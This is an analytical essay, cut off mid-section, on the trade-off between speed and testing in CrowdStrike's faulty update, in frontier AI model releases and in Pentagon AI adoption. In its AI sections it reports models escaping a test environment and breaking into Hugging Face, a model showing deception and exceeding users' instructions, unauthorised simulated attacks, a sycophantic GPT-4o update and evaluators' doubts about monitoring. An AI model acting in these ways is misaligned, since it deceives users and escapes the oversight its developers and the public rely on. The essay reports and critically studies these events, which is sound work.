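The necessary wait depends on the fault. This one crashed a computer the next time a named pipe triggered the sensor, which normally happens soon after the file loads, so a test on a few of CrowdStrike's own machines would have taken minutes. If the company had skipped that test but first sent the file to 1% of customers' computers, and stopped when they crashed, it would have disabled about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. A fault that gradually slows computers down would take longer to notice.

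CrowdStrike's two reviews do not estimate how much protection would be lost during a delay, but an invented example shows how to weigh that loss against the risk of a faulty update. Suppose that an update would prevent one break-in an hour that nothing else would stop, and that each break-in costs $5 million. Delaying the update for an hour then costs $5 million, and delaying it for a day costs $120 million. Suppose also that a disastrous fault costs $5.4 billion, and that the delay would avoid nearly all of that loss. An hour's delay is worthwhile if more than one update in 1,080 has such a fault. The threshold is one in 45 for a day's delay and about one in 6,500 for a ten-minute test.

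A company that sent three such updates a day and had one disaster every two years would have a fault rate of about one in 2,200. On these figures, it should test each update for ten minutes but not hold it for an hour. But an update that only collects data prevents few break-ins on its first day, so even a full day's delay does little harm. CrowdStrike sent both kinds of update by the same route, and so applied the strongest argument for speed to files that did not need it.

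### A fast lane for live attacks

Some attacks do move too quickly for a day of staged release. In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread through company networks and crippled some within hours. US officials later estimated the damage at about $10 billion. A security company that knew how to block NotPetya that morning would have been wrong to protect 1% of its customers and wait until the next day to help the rest. But the attackers first distributed NotPetya through a tampered update to Ukrainian accounting software, and sending updates to everyone at once also helps an attacker who gains control of the updates.

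An emergency release process is easier to defend if someone has to justify each use of it. The supplier could require an engineer to name the attack that makes an update urgent, and have a colleague who did not write the update decide whether it qualifies. The update could go first to the customers most exposed to the attack. Even then, the supplier should load the exact file on real computers before release, since that takes minutes. Afterwards, it could review whether the attack was as urgent as the engineer claimed. CrowdStrike did not require anyone to make or defend such a claim, so nothing prompted staff to notice that a routine file was being released through the emergency process.

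The company also had a commercial reason to favour speed, because customers pay it to detect threats quickly. It bore only part of the cost of a mistake. From the outage until the end of April 2026, it recorded about $196 million in related expenses after insurance, according to its filings. That is less than 4% of Parametrix's estimate of losses at the largest American companies, though the expenses exclude the concessions CrowdStrike offered customers to keep their business. Customers therefore had more to lose from a bad update than CrowdStrike did, but had no say in when they received one. This doesn't prove that the company exaggerated the need for speed.

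### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

CrowdStrike published its root-cause analysis on 6 August, 18 days after the outage. By then it had corrected the mismatch and was preparing a fix for existing sensors. It had also begun to:

- test every new content entry, instead of relying on the one-off test of its template;
- test each field of a template with something other than a wildcard;
- release content in stages;
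- let customers choose where and when to install content updates.

CrowdStrike kept its separate route for content but stopped sending each file to everyone at once. It made this change quickly, which is good evidence that staged release had been practical before the outage. The company also had two outside firms review the sensor's code and began an independent review of its process from development to release.

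Control over timing lets a hospital update its office computers first and its intensive-care computers the next day. It also shifts part of the risk to customers, who usually know less than CrowdStrike about how dangerous a new attack is, so a cautious customer may postpone an update it needs immediately. CrowdStrike now offers release notes on content updates, which should help customers decide when to install them, as long as the notes distinguish updates that respond to a live attack from those for routine data collection.

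By June 2025 Microsoft required other security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually, monitor the effects and test their incident response plans. It also announced a tool for repairing large numbers of computers that cannot start, and a preview of Windows features that would let security products run outside the kernel.

Moving security software out of the kernel would limit the harm from a fault that testers miss, since a crash would be more likely to stop the security program than the whole computer. But a program outside the kernel may be able to monitor less and be easier for attackers to disable. In its root-cause analysis, CrowdStrike agreed to move functions out of the kernel as Windows allows it, but said significant work remained before a robust product could do without a kernel driver. Microsoft sells competing security software, so its rivals have reason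 to check that it accepts the same restrictions.

### Where the lawsuits stand

By mid-2026, courts had dismissed most of the major lawsuits over the outage. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in CrowdStrike's annual report, records that a court dismissed a shareholder suit in January 2026 and that the judgment is final. Courts dismissed several related suits against the company's directors and officers that spring.

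Airline passengers also lost their case against CrowdStrike. A federal judge dismissed it in June 2025, ruling that a law deregulating airlines barred their claims, so the court did not decide whether CrowdStrike had been careless. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal in May 2026 without giving reasons. Chiem (2026) reports in *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit* that the passengers then asked the full court to reconsider.

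Some customers have recovered losses from their own insurers instead. United Airlines says seven insurers paid its claim over the outage, and it is suing an eighth, Homesite, for a further $5 million, according to Insurance Business's *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026).

Delta's case is the most likely to test the fast route itself. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that in May 2025 a Georgia judge let the airline try to prove that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent. The judge also allowed a computer trespass claim, which concerns whether CrowdStrike had permission to change Delta's computers in this way. CrowdStrike argues that its contract authorised the updates. According to ch-aviation, Delta alleges that the company secretly altered how it delivered updates to avoid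 regulatory scrutiny. If Delta proves that, the fast route would be a case of strategic urgency and not just poor design.

The ruling is weak evidence that Delta will win, because Georgia courts dismiss a case at this stage only if they are certain that no claim could succeed. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* makes this point and reports that CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the contract to limit any damages to single-digit millions of dollars. In its June 2026 quarterly report, CrowdStrike (2026) said that the two sides were still gathering evidence. It also said that it was answering requests from the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission for information about the outage and other matters.

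## AI companies' decisions to release models

The companies that build the most capable AI models mostly decide for themselves how long to test a model and when to release it. They often argue that if they wait, a competitor will release first, and the competitor can argue the same about them. Journalists reported in 2024 and 2025 that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had rushed its safety tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have also written policies that let them take fewer precautions if other companies are less careful. But in September 2026 OpenAI cancelled a planned launch because the model had done badly in safety tests.

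### What companies check, and who decides

Before a major release, a company tests the model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. It also tests for misbehaviour, such as lying to users or taking unauthorised actions. It has people try to defeat the safeguards, which include training that makes the model refuse harmful requests and monitors that block them. The company summarises the results in a "system card", which it usually publishes on the day of release.

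OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, sets two levels of capability. A model is High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open up new ones. The framework calls for adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases a High model, and for safeguards during the development of a Critical one. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, but the company's leaders make the decision.

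No American regulator has to approve an AI model before its release, unlike a drug, which needs FDA approval, or an airliner, which needs FAA approval. State and European laws impose some duties, but companies still largely choose which tests to run, how long to run them and what results would stop a release.

Good results can also be hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI made a related criticism in *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026), saying that published tests may not match how people use a model. Chan also said that companies had run models internally without safeguards, so a model can do harm before anyone decides to release it. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging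 Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### A race between two companies

A simple model shows how each company's reason to cut testing can come from the other. Suppose two companies are about to release rival products, and each can test for eight weeks or two. If they choose the same period, each earns 50. A company that releases six weeks after its rival loses 20, but the rival gains only 8, because some customers put off buying. Each short test also adds a 5% chance of a serious accident that costs both companies 200 in lost trust and new restrictions, or 10 on average. One company's expected profit is then:

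| | Rival tests for eight weeks | Rival tests for two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests for eight weeks | 50 | 20 |
| Company tests for two weeks | 48 | 30 |

A company that expects its rival to test fully should do the same, because it would get 50 rather than 48. If it expects the rival to cut testing, it should cut too, because it would get 30 rather than 20. Cutting is the better choice once a company thinks there is more than a one in six chance that its rival will cut. Both companies may therefore end up with 30 instead of 50, even though neither wants to cut first. The claim that a rival will release early can become true just because both companies believe it.

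If the head start were worth 20 instead of 8, a company would earn 60 by cutting testing while its rival tested fully. It would then cut testing regardless of what the rival did, so citing the rival would be an excuse. It is therefore worth asking a company that cites a rival whether it would run the full test if the rival provably did.

The public has more at stake than either company. Suppose an accident costs everyone else 2,000, and getting a model six weeks early is worth 60 to its users. Ignoring sales, a short test with a 5% risk of an accident costs 120 on average, twice what users gain. The short test is worthwhile only if it adds less than 2.5 percentage points to the risk. But a company that expects its rival to shorten its test will do the same until the added risk reaches 10 points, where its own expected loss equals the 20 it would lose by coming second. When the added risk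 is between 2.5 and 10 points, the company therefore benefits from a short test that harms the public.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) analyses a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. As more firms join, each puts a larger share into speed, which raises the risk of catastrophe. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

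For example, suppose a firm that stays out faces a 30% chance of a catastrophe in which it would lose 200, so its expected loss is 60. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 35%, but the firm has a 20% chance of winning 100 if the catastrophe does not happen. Its expected loss is then 70 − 13 = 57. Joining is slightly better for the firm and worse for everyone else.

In the Chicago model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it can also reduce the risk, because they can do more safety work. Restricting resources to slow firms down is therefore not always the safer policy. In the same model, a firm that credibly commits to caution can lead its rivals to slow down. Gan (2026) is less optimistic about such commitments, finding in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that one company's restraint achieves much less than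 a rule that binds them all.

Competition may improve safety where customers can see the difference. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models companies that build products on another company's AI model. Competition generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, although the supplier of the model may invest too little. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly argues that fierce competition should encourage safety work against many kinds of accident, but that companies neglect catastrophic risks. Customers can switch after a chatbot gives offensive answers, but they can't easily tell which company has done more to prevent a rare disaster.

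### China, and people who need the model now

Some people argue that American companies must hurry or China will take the lead. The strength of this argument depends on the size of the lead and on what the delay holds up. If an American company is four months ahead, six more weeks of testing would cut its lead to about 11 weeks. It may lose less than six weeks, because it can develop its next model while testing the current one, and Chinese companies can't study an unreleased model. Pausing development would lose more of the lead than delaying a release.

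*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the fear of coming second will lead both countries to race, even though a catastrophe would hurt both. This explains why they might race, but it doesn't show that they should. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reason for racing counts against it. If AI far beyond human ability would bring a decisive military advantage, a race to build it makes both war between great powers and loss of control over the AI more likely. Someone could accept all this and still want to go fast if they thought China would race whatever the United States did. The disagreement is then about whether American restraint, or an agreement that each side could verify, would change what China does.

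Cybersecurity teams have a better case for early access, because a model that finds security flaws can help them repair those flaws before attackers exploit them. But the developer could give them the model before everyone else. Suppose that, in the earlier example, early access for defenders brings 40 of the 60 in benefits and a tenth of the accident risk, which is an average harm of 12. Giving everyone else early access too would add 20 in benefits and an average harm of 108. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a plan of this kind for GPT-6 Astra, in which a group of testers would get the model's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities first.

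A quick release can also help ordinary users if the new model is safer than the one they already have, but a model can improve in one respect and get worse in another. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessor, so a delay would have left people using a model that was worse in this respect. However, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

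In Gan's model, going slower can increase danger. A capable AI system creates some risk every month it is in use, but each month also gives researchers time to learn how to make AI safer. If they learn nothing useful, going slower only prolongs exposure to the risk.

### GPT-4o's short tests and its flattering update

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet the launch date. One person told the paper that the company planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. A member of the testing team said the team had completed the tests, but not in the best way. OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

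These accounts are compatible, since a team can complete every planned test in a week and still have no time to investigate unexpected results. GPT-4o caused no catastrophe, but that is weak evidence that the tests were adequate, because the model was probably not capable enough to cause one.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to evaluate its newest models, down from months. A person who had tested GPT-4, an earlier model, said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into the work. OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient and that it had balanced speed and thoroughness well. Automation saves time on tests that a company already knows how to run, but it probably saves less time in finding dangers that nobody has thought to test for. That search may be what took the GPT-4 testers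 two months.

Later that month OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, and it could reinforce their anger or encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after releasing it. In two published explanations, the company said it had started using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

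OpenAI would not necessarily have caught this fault with more time. The trial was a form of staged release, but it measured whether people liked the model, and many people like flattery. The company also had no urgent reason to overrule its expert testers, since users already had a working version of GPT-4o. It later promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the model's numerical results were good.

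### Rules that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI's charter, as quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), expresses concern about AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". In April 2025 the company revised its Preparedness Framework to allow for such a race. It said it may "adjust our requirements" if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". The policy sets four conditions:

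- OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that this has happened.
- The change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective" than the other developer's.

OpenAI reasons that strict safeguards on its own model prevent less harm once a rival has released a dangerous system. This can be true, because someone who wants help with an attack could use the rival's model. But a second unguarded model still adds some risk, especially if it is more capable or more widely used. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, told Fortune that the clause signalled that none of OpenAI's safety promises was fixed, and warned of a race to the bottom.

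The conditions would limit such a race but not prevent it. If every company adopted them, each could lower its safeguards almost to the level of the least careful company, but no further. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether it had met the second condition, at a time when it stood to lose customers by waiting.

Anthropic had included a similar clause in a footnote to its own policy in 2024. It made a larger change in February 2026, during a separate contract dispute with the Pentagon. It dropped the unconditional promise in its original 2023 policy to pause training if a model's capabilities outran its safeguards. According to Time magazine, Anthropic now promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to "delay" development if its leaders believe both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

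The policy says that if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the change as a sign that safety methods were not keeping up with capabilities, and worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

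Anthropic's argument is reasonable if its rivals would not respond to a pause. Its weakness is the condition about leading. When the top companies are roughly level, none can be sure that it leads, so each could use the same rule and none would delay. In return for dropping the old promise, Anthropic agreed to publish regular risk reports, which outsiders can examine.

### GPT-5.6, and the model OpenAI did not release

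In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The request came out of talks with the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science policy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview.

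OpenAI treated the GPT-5.6 models as High for both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, and kept testing them during the preview. The preview gave early users the benefits sooner while limiting how many people could misuse the models. But the government had only made an informal request, which leaves a company with no settled rule about which models need a preview or how long one should last.

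GPT-6 Astra followed in September, also in stages. OpenAI planned to release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that, according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, the model showed a high level of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked it to do without checking back. These faults are worse together, because a model that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its actions is hard to correct.

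OpenAI made the decision itself, though it had drawbacks for the company. Its annual developer event was the next day, and Jackson reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson also considers the suspicion that the announcement was a publicity stunt, and points out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

The decision shows that a company can give up a launch in the middle of a race. The example of the two companies suggests why. A company should hold back, whatever its rival does, once its own expected loss from an accident exceeds what it would lose by coming second. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had strong reasons to expect larger losses. Gioino reports that OpenAI had also just disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months. A company without that recent history might have gone ahead after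 seeing the same results.

Academics quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly praised the decision but did not want to depend on such choices. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called for independent oversight. Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying problem, so a developer needs evidence that the improvement holds beyond those tests.

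That warning applies to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November, 50 days after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had said it would use GPT-6.1 Astra's base model for later versions. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on deception and on the company's internal use of the model. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the model reached ChatGPT Work, a coding tool and outside developers at the same time.

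Two weeks later, the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute said this supported OpenAI's rating of the model as Critical for cybersecurity. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards for the tests, and the network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that any customer could do the same. But the release was safe only if OpenAI's safeguards work, and the company had less than two months to check them and repair the faults that had stopped the previous version.

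### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have usually had limited access and little time. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations also publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

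Some redaction is justified, because a detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard would help attackers. Delay is harder to justify when a launch is near. If a critical report comes out a month after release, customers are already using the model and outsiders can no longer influence the decision to release it. The companies could reduce this problem by letting evaluators publish at least their overall conclusion on the day of release. Unlike bank examiners, the evaluators also have no regulator that can act on their findings.

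METR's 20 October review of an Anthropic risk report shows how useful access to unpublished evidence can be. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that its models pursue goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's reassurance becomes less useful as models become more capable, and Anthropic released a more capable model less than three weeks after the review.

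The White House has preferred voluntary audits. On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on "super intelligence" that commits them to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord sets no penalties. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. Such audits could catch a badly tested model, but Gan points out that the accord does not limit how fast companies develop new models, so each company still gains as much as before from speeding up.

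### Disclosure laws and staff who object

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If a company makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A company that relaxes its framework because of a rival must therefore justify the change publicly, but state officials can't refuse it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size.

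The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. The Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. But companies do not need its approval to release a model, so it would usually act after people had begun using the model.

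All these checks work better if employees can report what they see. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", the Associated Press reported. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done.

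The public evidence does not show who is right. Companies need to protect confidential information, and a researcher could break a reasonable rule for a good purpose. But even a justified dismissal can make other employees more cautious with evaluators if they don't know what is allowed. The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the case had discouraged internal disagreement.

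SB 53 protects some safety staff who report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not list private evaluators such as METR. An employee who takes a concern to METR may therefore have less protection than one who takes it to a government office, even if METR is better placed to understand it. AI companies and embedded evaluators could address this by specifying in every agreement what staff may tell the evaluator and protecting staff who share that information.

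### Proposals for shared limits

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and the heads of other AI companies soon supported the idea. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed a letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in front. The objection is serious because a limit that stops the leaders from competing on capability could also protect their profits.

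Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal on 30 November. AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. A shared limit would remove some of the reason to race, unlike the clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that lets the company relax its rules when a rival does.

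OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely next words, so lower is better. One advantage is that evaluators could calculate it for any model they had access to, including one a company uses only internally.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity is a poor basis for a limit because it misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. Such a limit would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error on tasks. A company at the limit could use this method to make its model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text. A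 combination of tests would be harder to evade, but companies would find it harder to agree on.

Gan's model suggests that limiting speed might greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe. In the model, three companies race from AI that can automate the engineering of other AI systems to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Without a limit, they take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three follow the same limit on the computing power they use to make models more capable, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. If they instead keep racing but each must spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, the chance falls only to 54%. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not estimates. The benefit of delay also depends on Gan's assumption that safety research progresses steadily, with half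 of it needing no dedicated computing power.

Companies might also slow down without a binding rule. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety improves at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible once capabilities get ahead of safety. The firms race if the danger is low and slow down out of self-interest if it is high enough. In between, either outcome is possible, and which one occurs can depend on what each firm expects the other to do.

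Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until release, because one firm can build a large lead before its rivals respond. A limit that covered only released models would not solve this problem. Evaluators inside each company could confirm to the others that it was keeping to the limit, but only if the company let them publish that finding promptly.

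## The Pentagon's wartime approach to adopting AI

In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, cut most of the civilian posts at the office that oversees weapons testing. In January 2026 he ordered the military to have new AI models in use within 30 days of their release, and created a board to waive rules that stood in the way. The department has since missed its deadline for demonstrating its main AI projects, and it took months to approve two chatbots for office work. But within two months of the order, commanders were using a model from Anthropic to choose targets in a war with Iran, while Hegseth was barring the company from military work.

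### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

Hegseth set out the policy in a six-page memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, which Congress has not renamed. Hegseth describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and tells officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum gives no estimate of either risk, and it applies the claim equally to software that fills in forms and software that helps to plan attacks. Its main orders are:

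- Troops must have the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release. This is a "primary procurement criterion" for future models.
- Officials must remove "blockers", a list that includes security approvals, testing and certification, contracting and hiring rules. They must weigh risks "as if we were at war".
- A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that no statute imposes, and can refer other obstacles upwards for immediate resolution.
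- The leaders of seven "pace-setting projects" must report progress every month, and military users must demonstrate each project within six months, by 9 July.
- Within 180 days, new AI contracts must allow "any lawful use", so that a supplier cannot forbid something the law permits.

The board cannot waive the operational testing that Congress requires before a major weapons programme goes into full production. But the department's own rules set much of the detail, such as how realistic a test must be and who must sign the result, so the board could leave a legally required test in place and remove much of what makes it useful. Many AI tools are not major weapons programmes, so fewer laws protect the checks on them.

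According to WashingtonExec (2026), Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, noted that the memorandum mentions no compensating controls for these waivers. Such a control might limit a tool to a few dozen users until testers finish the work that the board let them postpone. The under secretary for research and engineering, who is in charge of the board that grants the waivers, also receives the monthly progress reports and therefore has a strong interest in keeping the projects moving.

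Hegseth asked for more measures of speed than of reliability. Officials must report how fast they deploy the projects and rank a wider group of AI efforts by "speed and impact". They must also measure how much people use each system and how it affects the mission, and future funding will depend mainly on those results. Officials could count accuracy as part of the effect on the mission, but the memorandum does not require anyone to report how often a system is wrong, so a popular tool that made frequent mistakes could keep its funding. The only new test of a model's answers is a benchmark for "objectivity", meant to exclude models with ideological "tuning".

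### Security approval and operational testing

Before software runs on a military network, an official must review its security risks and sign an authorization to operate. Hegseth wants offices to accept each other's authorizations more readily, which saves duplicate work if they use the same software in the same way. The authorization mainly covers whether an attacker could break in or steal data, so a model can pass and still give wrong answers.

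The Army is trying to make this check faster. Mitchell (2026) reports in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* that a new system for accrediting suppliers' software opened on 23 October, and that the Army plans to have AI models help with the security testing. Speeding up the check is better than waiving it, provided the models find the flaws human testers would have found.

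The Pentagon's independent test office oversees operational testing by troops, and it judged two of the mine-resistant vehicles unsuitable. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30 and end contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. He expected this to save $300 million a year. Staffing later partly recovered.

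The office had 173 programmes to oversee in 2025, or about 1.4 for each of the original posts and nearly six for each of the 30. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) acknowledges that the changes streamlined some processes, but concludes that they reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors that they had to cover more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". They also feared that the armed services could avoid some tests by using a faster purchasing route. The warnings come from people whose colleagues had lost their jobs. They describe a risk rather than a known failure, but faults could go unreported if nobody had time to look for them.

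Having fewer testers may also slow testing. If testing becomes a bottleneck, officials can ask the board to waive it as a blocker. The Pentagon would then have created some of the urgency itself, because Hegseth's cuts helped cause the delay.

The smaller office that oversees the responsible use of AI was also understaffed, with only three of its ten posts filled by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

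### Missed deadlines, and 1,000 targets in a day

The department missed the July deadline for demonstrations and had said nothing about the projects' status by mid-August, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). At least one of the seven projects, GenAI.mil, is in use. The website, meant to give about three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini.

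Even there, approvals took much longer than 30 days. Hegseth said in a January speech that the Grok model would join the site later that month (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). Grok arrived on 31 August, along with OpenAI's ChatGPT. ChatGPT's approval followed months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. The memorandum evidently did not remove every check, at least for a supplier's first product. Later updates to an approved model may go faster.

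The most serious use came in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through the software company Palantir's Maven system, to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. American forces carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Claude was already running on classified networks before the memorandum, so the 30-day rule did not put it there.

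A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If a team needed ten minutes to check each target against the original images and a list of protected sites, seven teams would have to work around the clock. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a claim that Maven has since reached 5,000 targets in a day, which would take 35 teams. If one in 50 of those targets were wrong, the teams would have to catch 100 mistakes a day. The published totals do not show the actual error rate or how carefully people checked.

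The department continues to set itself short deadlines. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command on 2 October, and two months later project leaders set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### The case for speed

Hegseth's strongest argument is that rivals will not wait. If China's forces can find and strike targets faster than American forces can, the United States could lose a war or fail to deter one, and either would do far more harm than a faulty piece of software. The Brennan Center, which is critical of the military's rush to adopt AI, reports that Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, believes regulation and bureaucracy have already deprived the West of its ability to deter China. Palantir sells the military this kind of software, but that does not make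 the argument wrong.

Commercial models also improve quickly. If the department takes two years to approve one, troops will get a tool that its supplier has already replaced, while an enemy may be able to use the current version. Officials designed many of the old procedures for equipment that stays the same for decades. Even Kane and Chaudhry, who criticize the department's weak capacity for evaluation, think it was right to remove many of the barriers and should have done so sooner.

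Slow approval wastes ordinary working time too. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200, Fortune (2026) reports. Congress required about 1,400 such reports in 2020. If AI saved that much time on all of them, it would free about 270,000 hours a year, the work of roughly 140 people. (The reports are themselves a check on the department, so someone still needs to make sure they are true.)

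These arguments support adopting AI much faster than the military used to adopt software, but they give less support to a 30-day limit for every update. Suppose a company releases a new model every 90 days, and the department takes 75 days to test each one instead of 30. Troops then use the previous version for 45 more days out of every 90. During those days they still have AI, but without the latest improvements. The loss could be large if an update fixed a dangerous flaw, but officials could test that update first.

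Kane and Chaudhry mainly object that a rushed evaluation can defeat its own purpose. Operators may trust a fluent answer too much, particularly when it includes precise coordinates, or they may stop using a system after it fails in ways nobody warned them about. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Companies have since replaced those models, but the wide range is a good reason to test a model on the task troops will give it.

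### Office work and targeting need different checks

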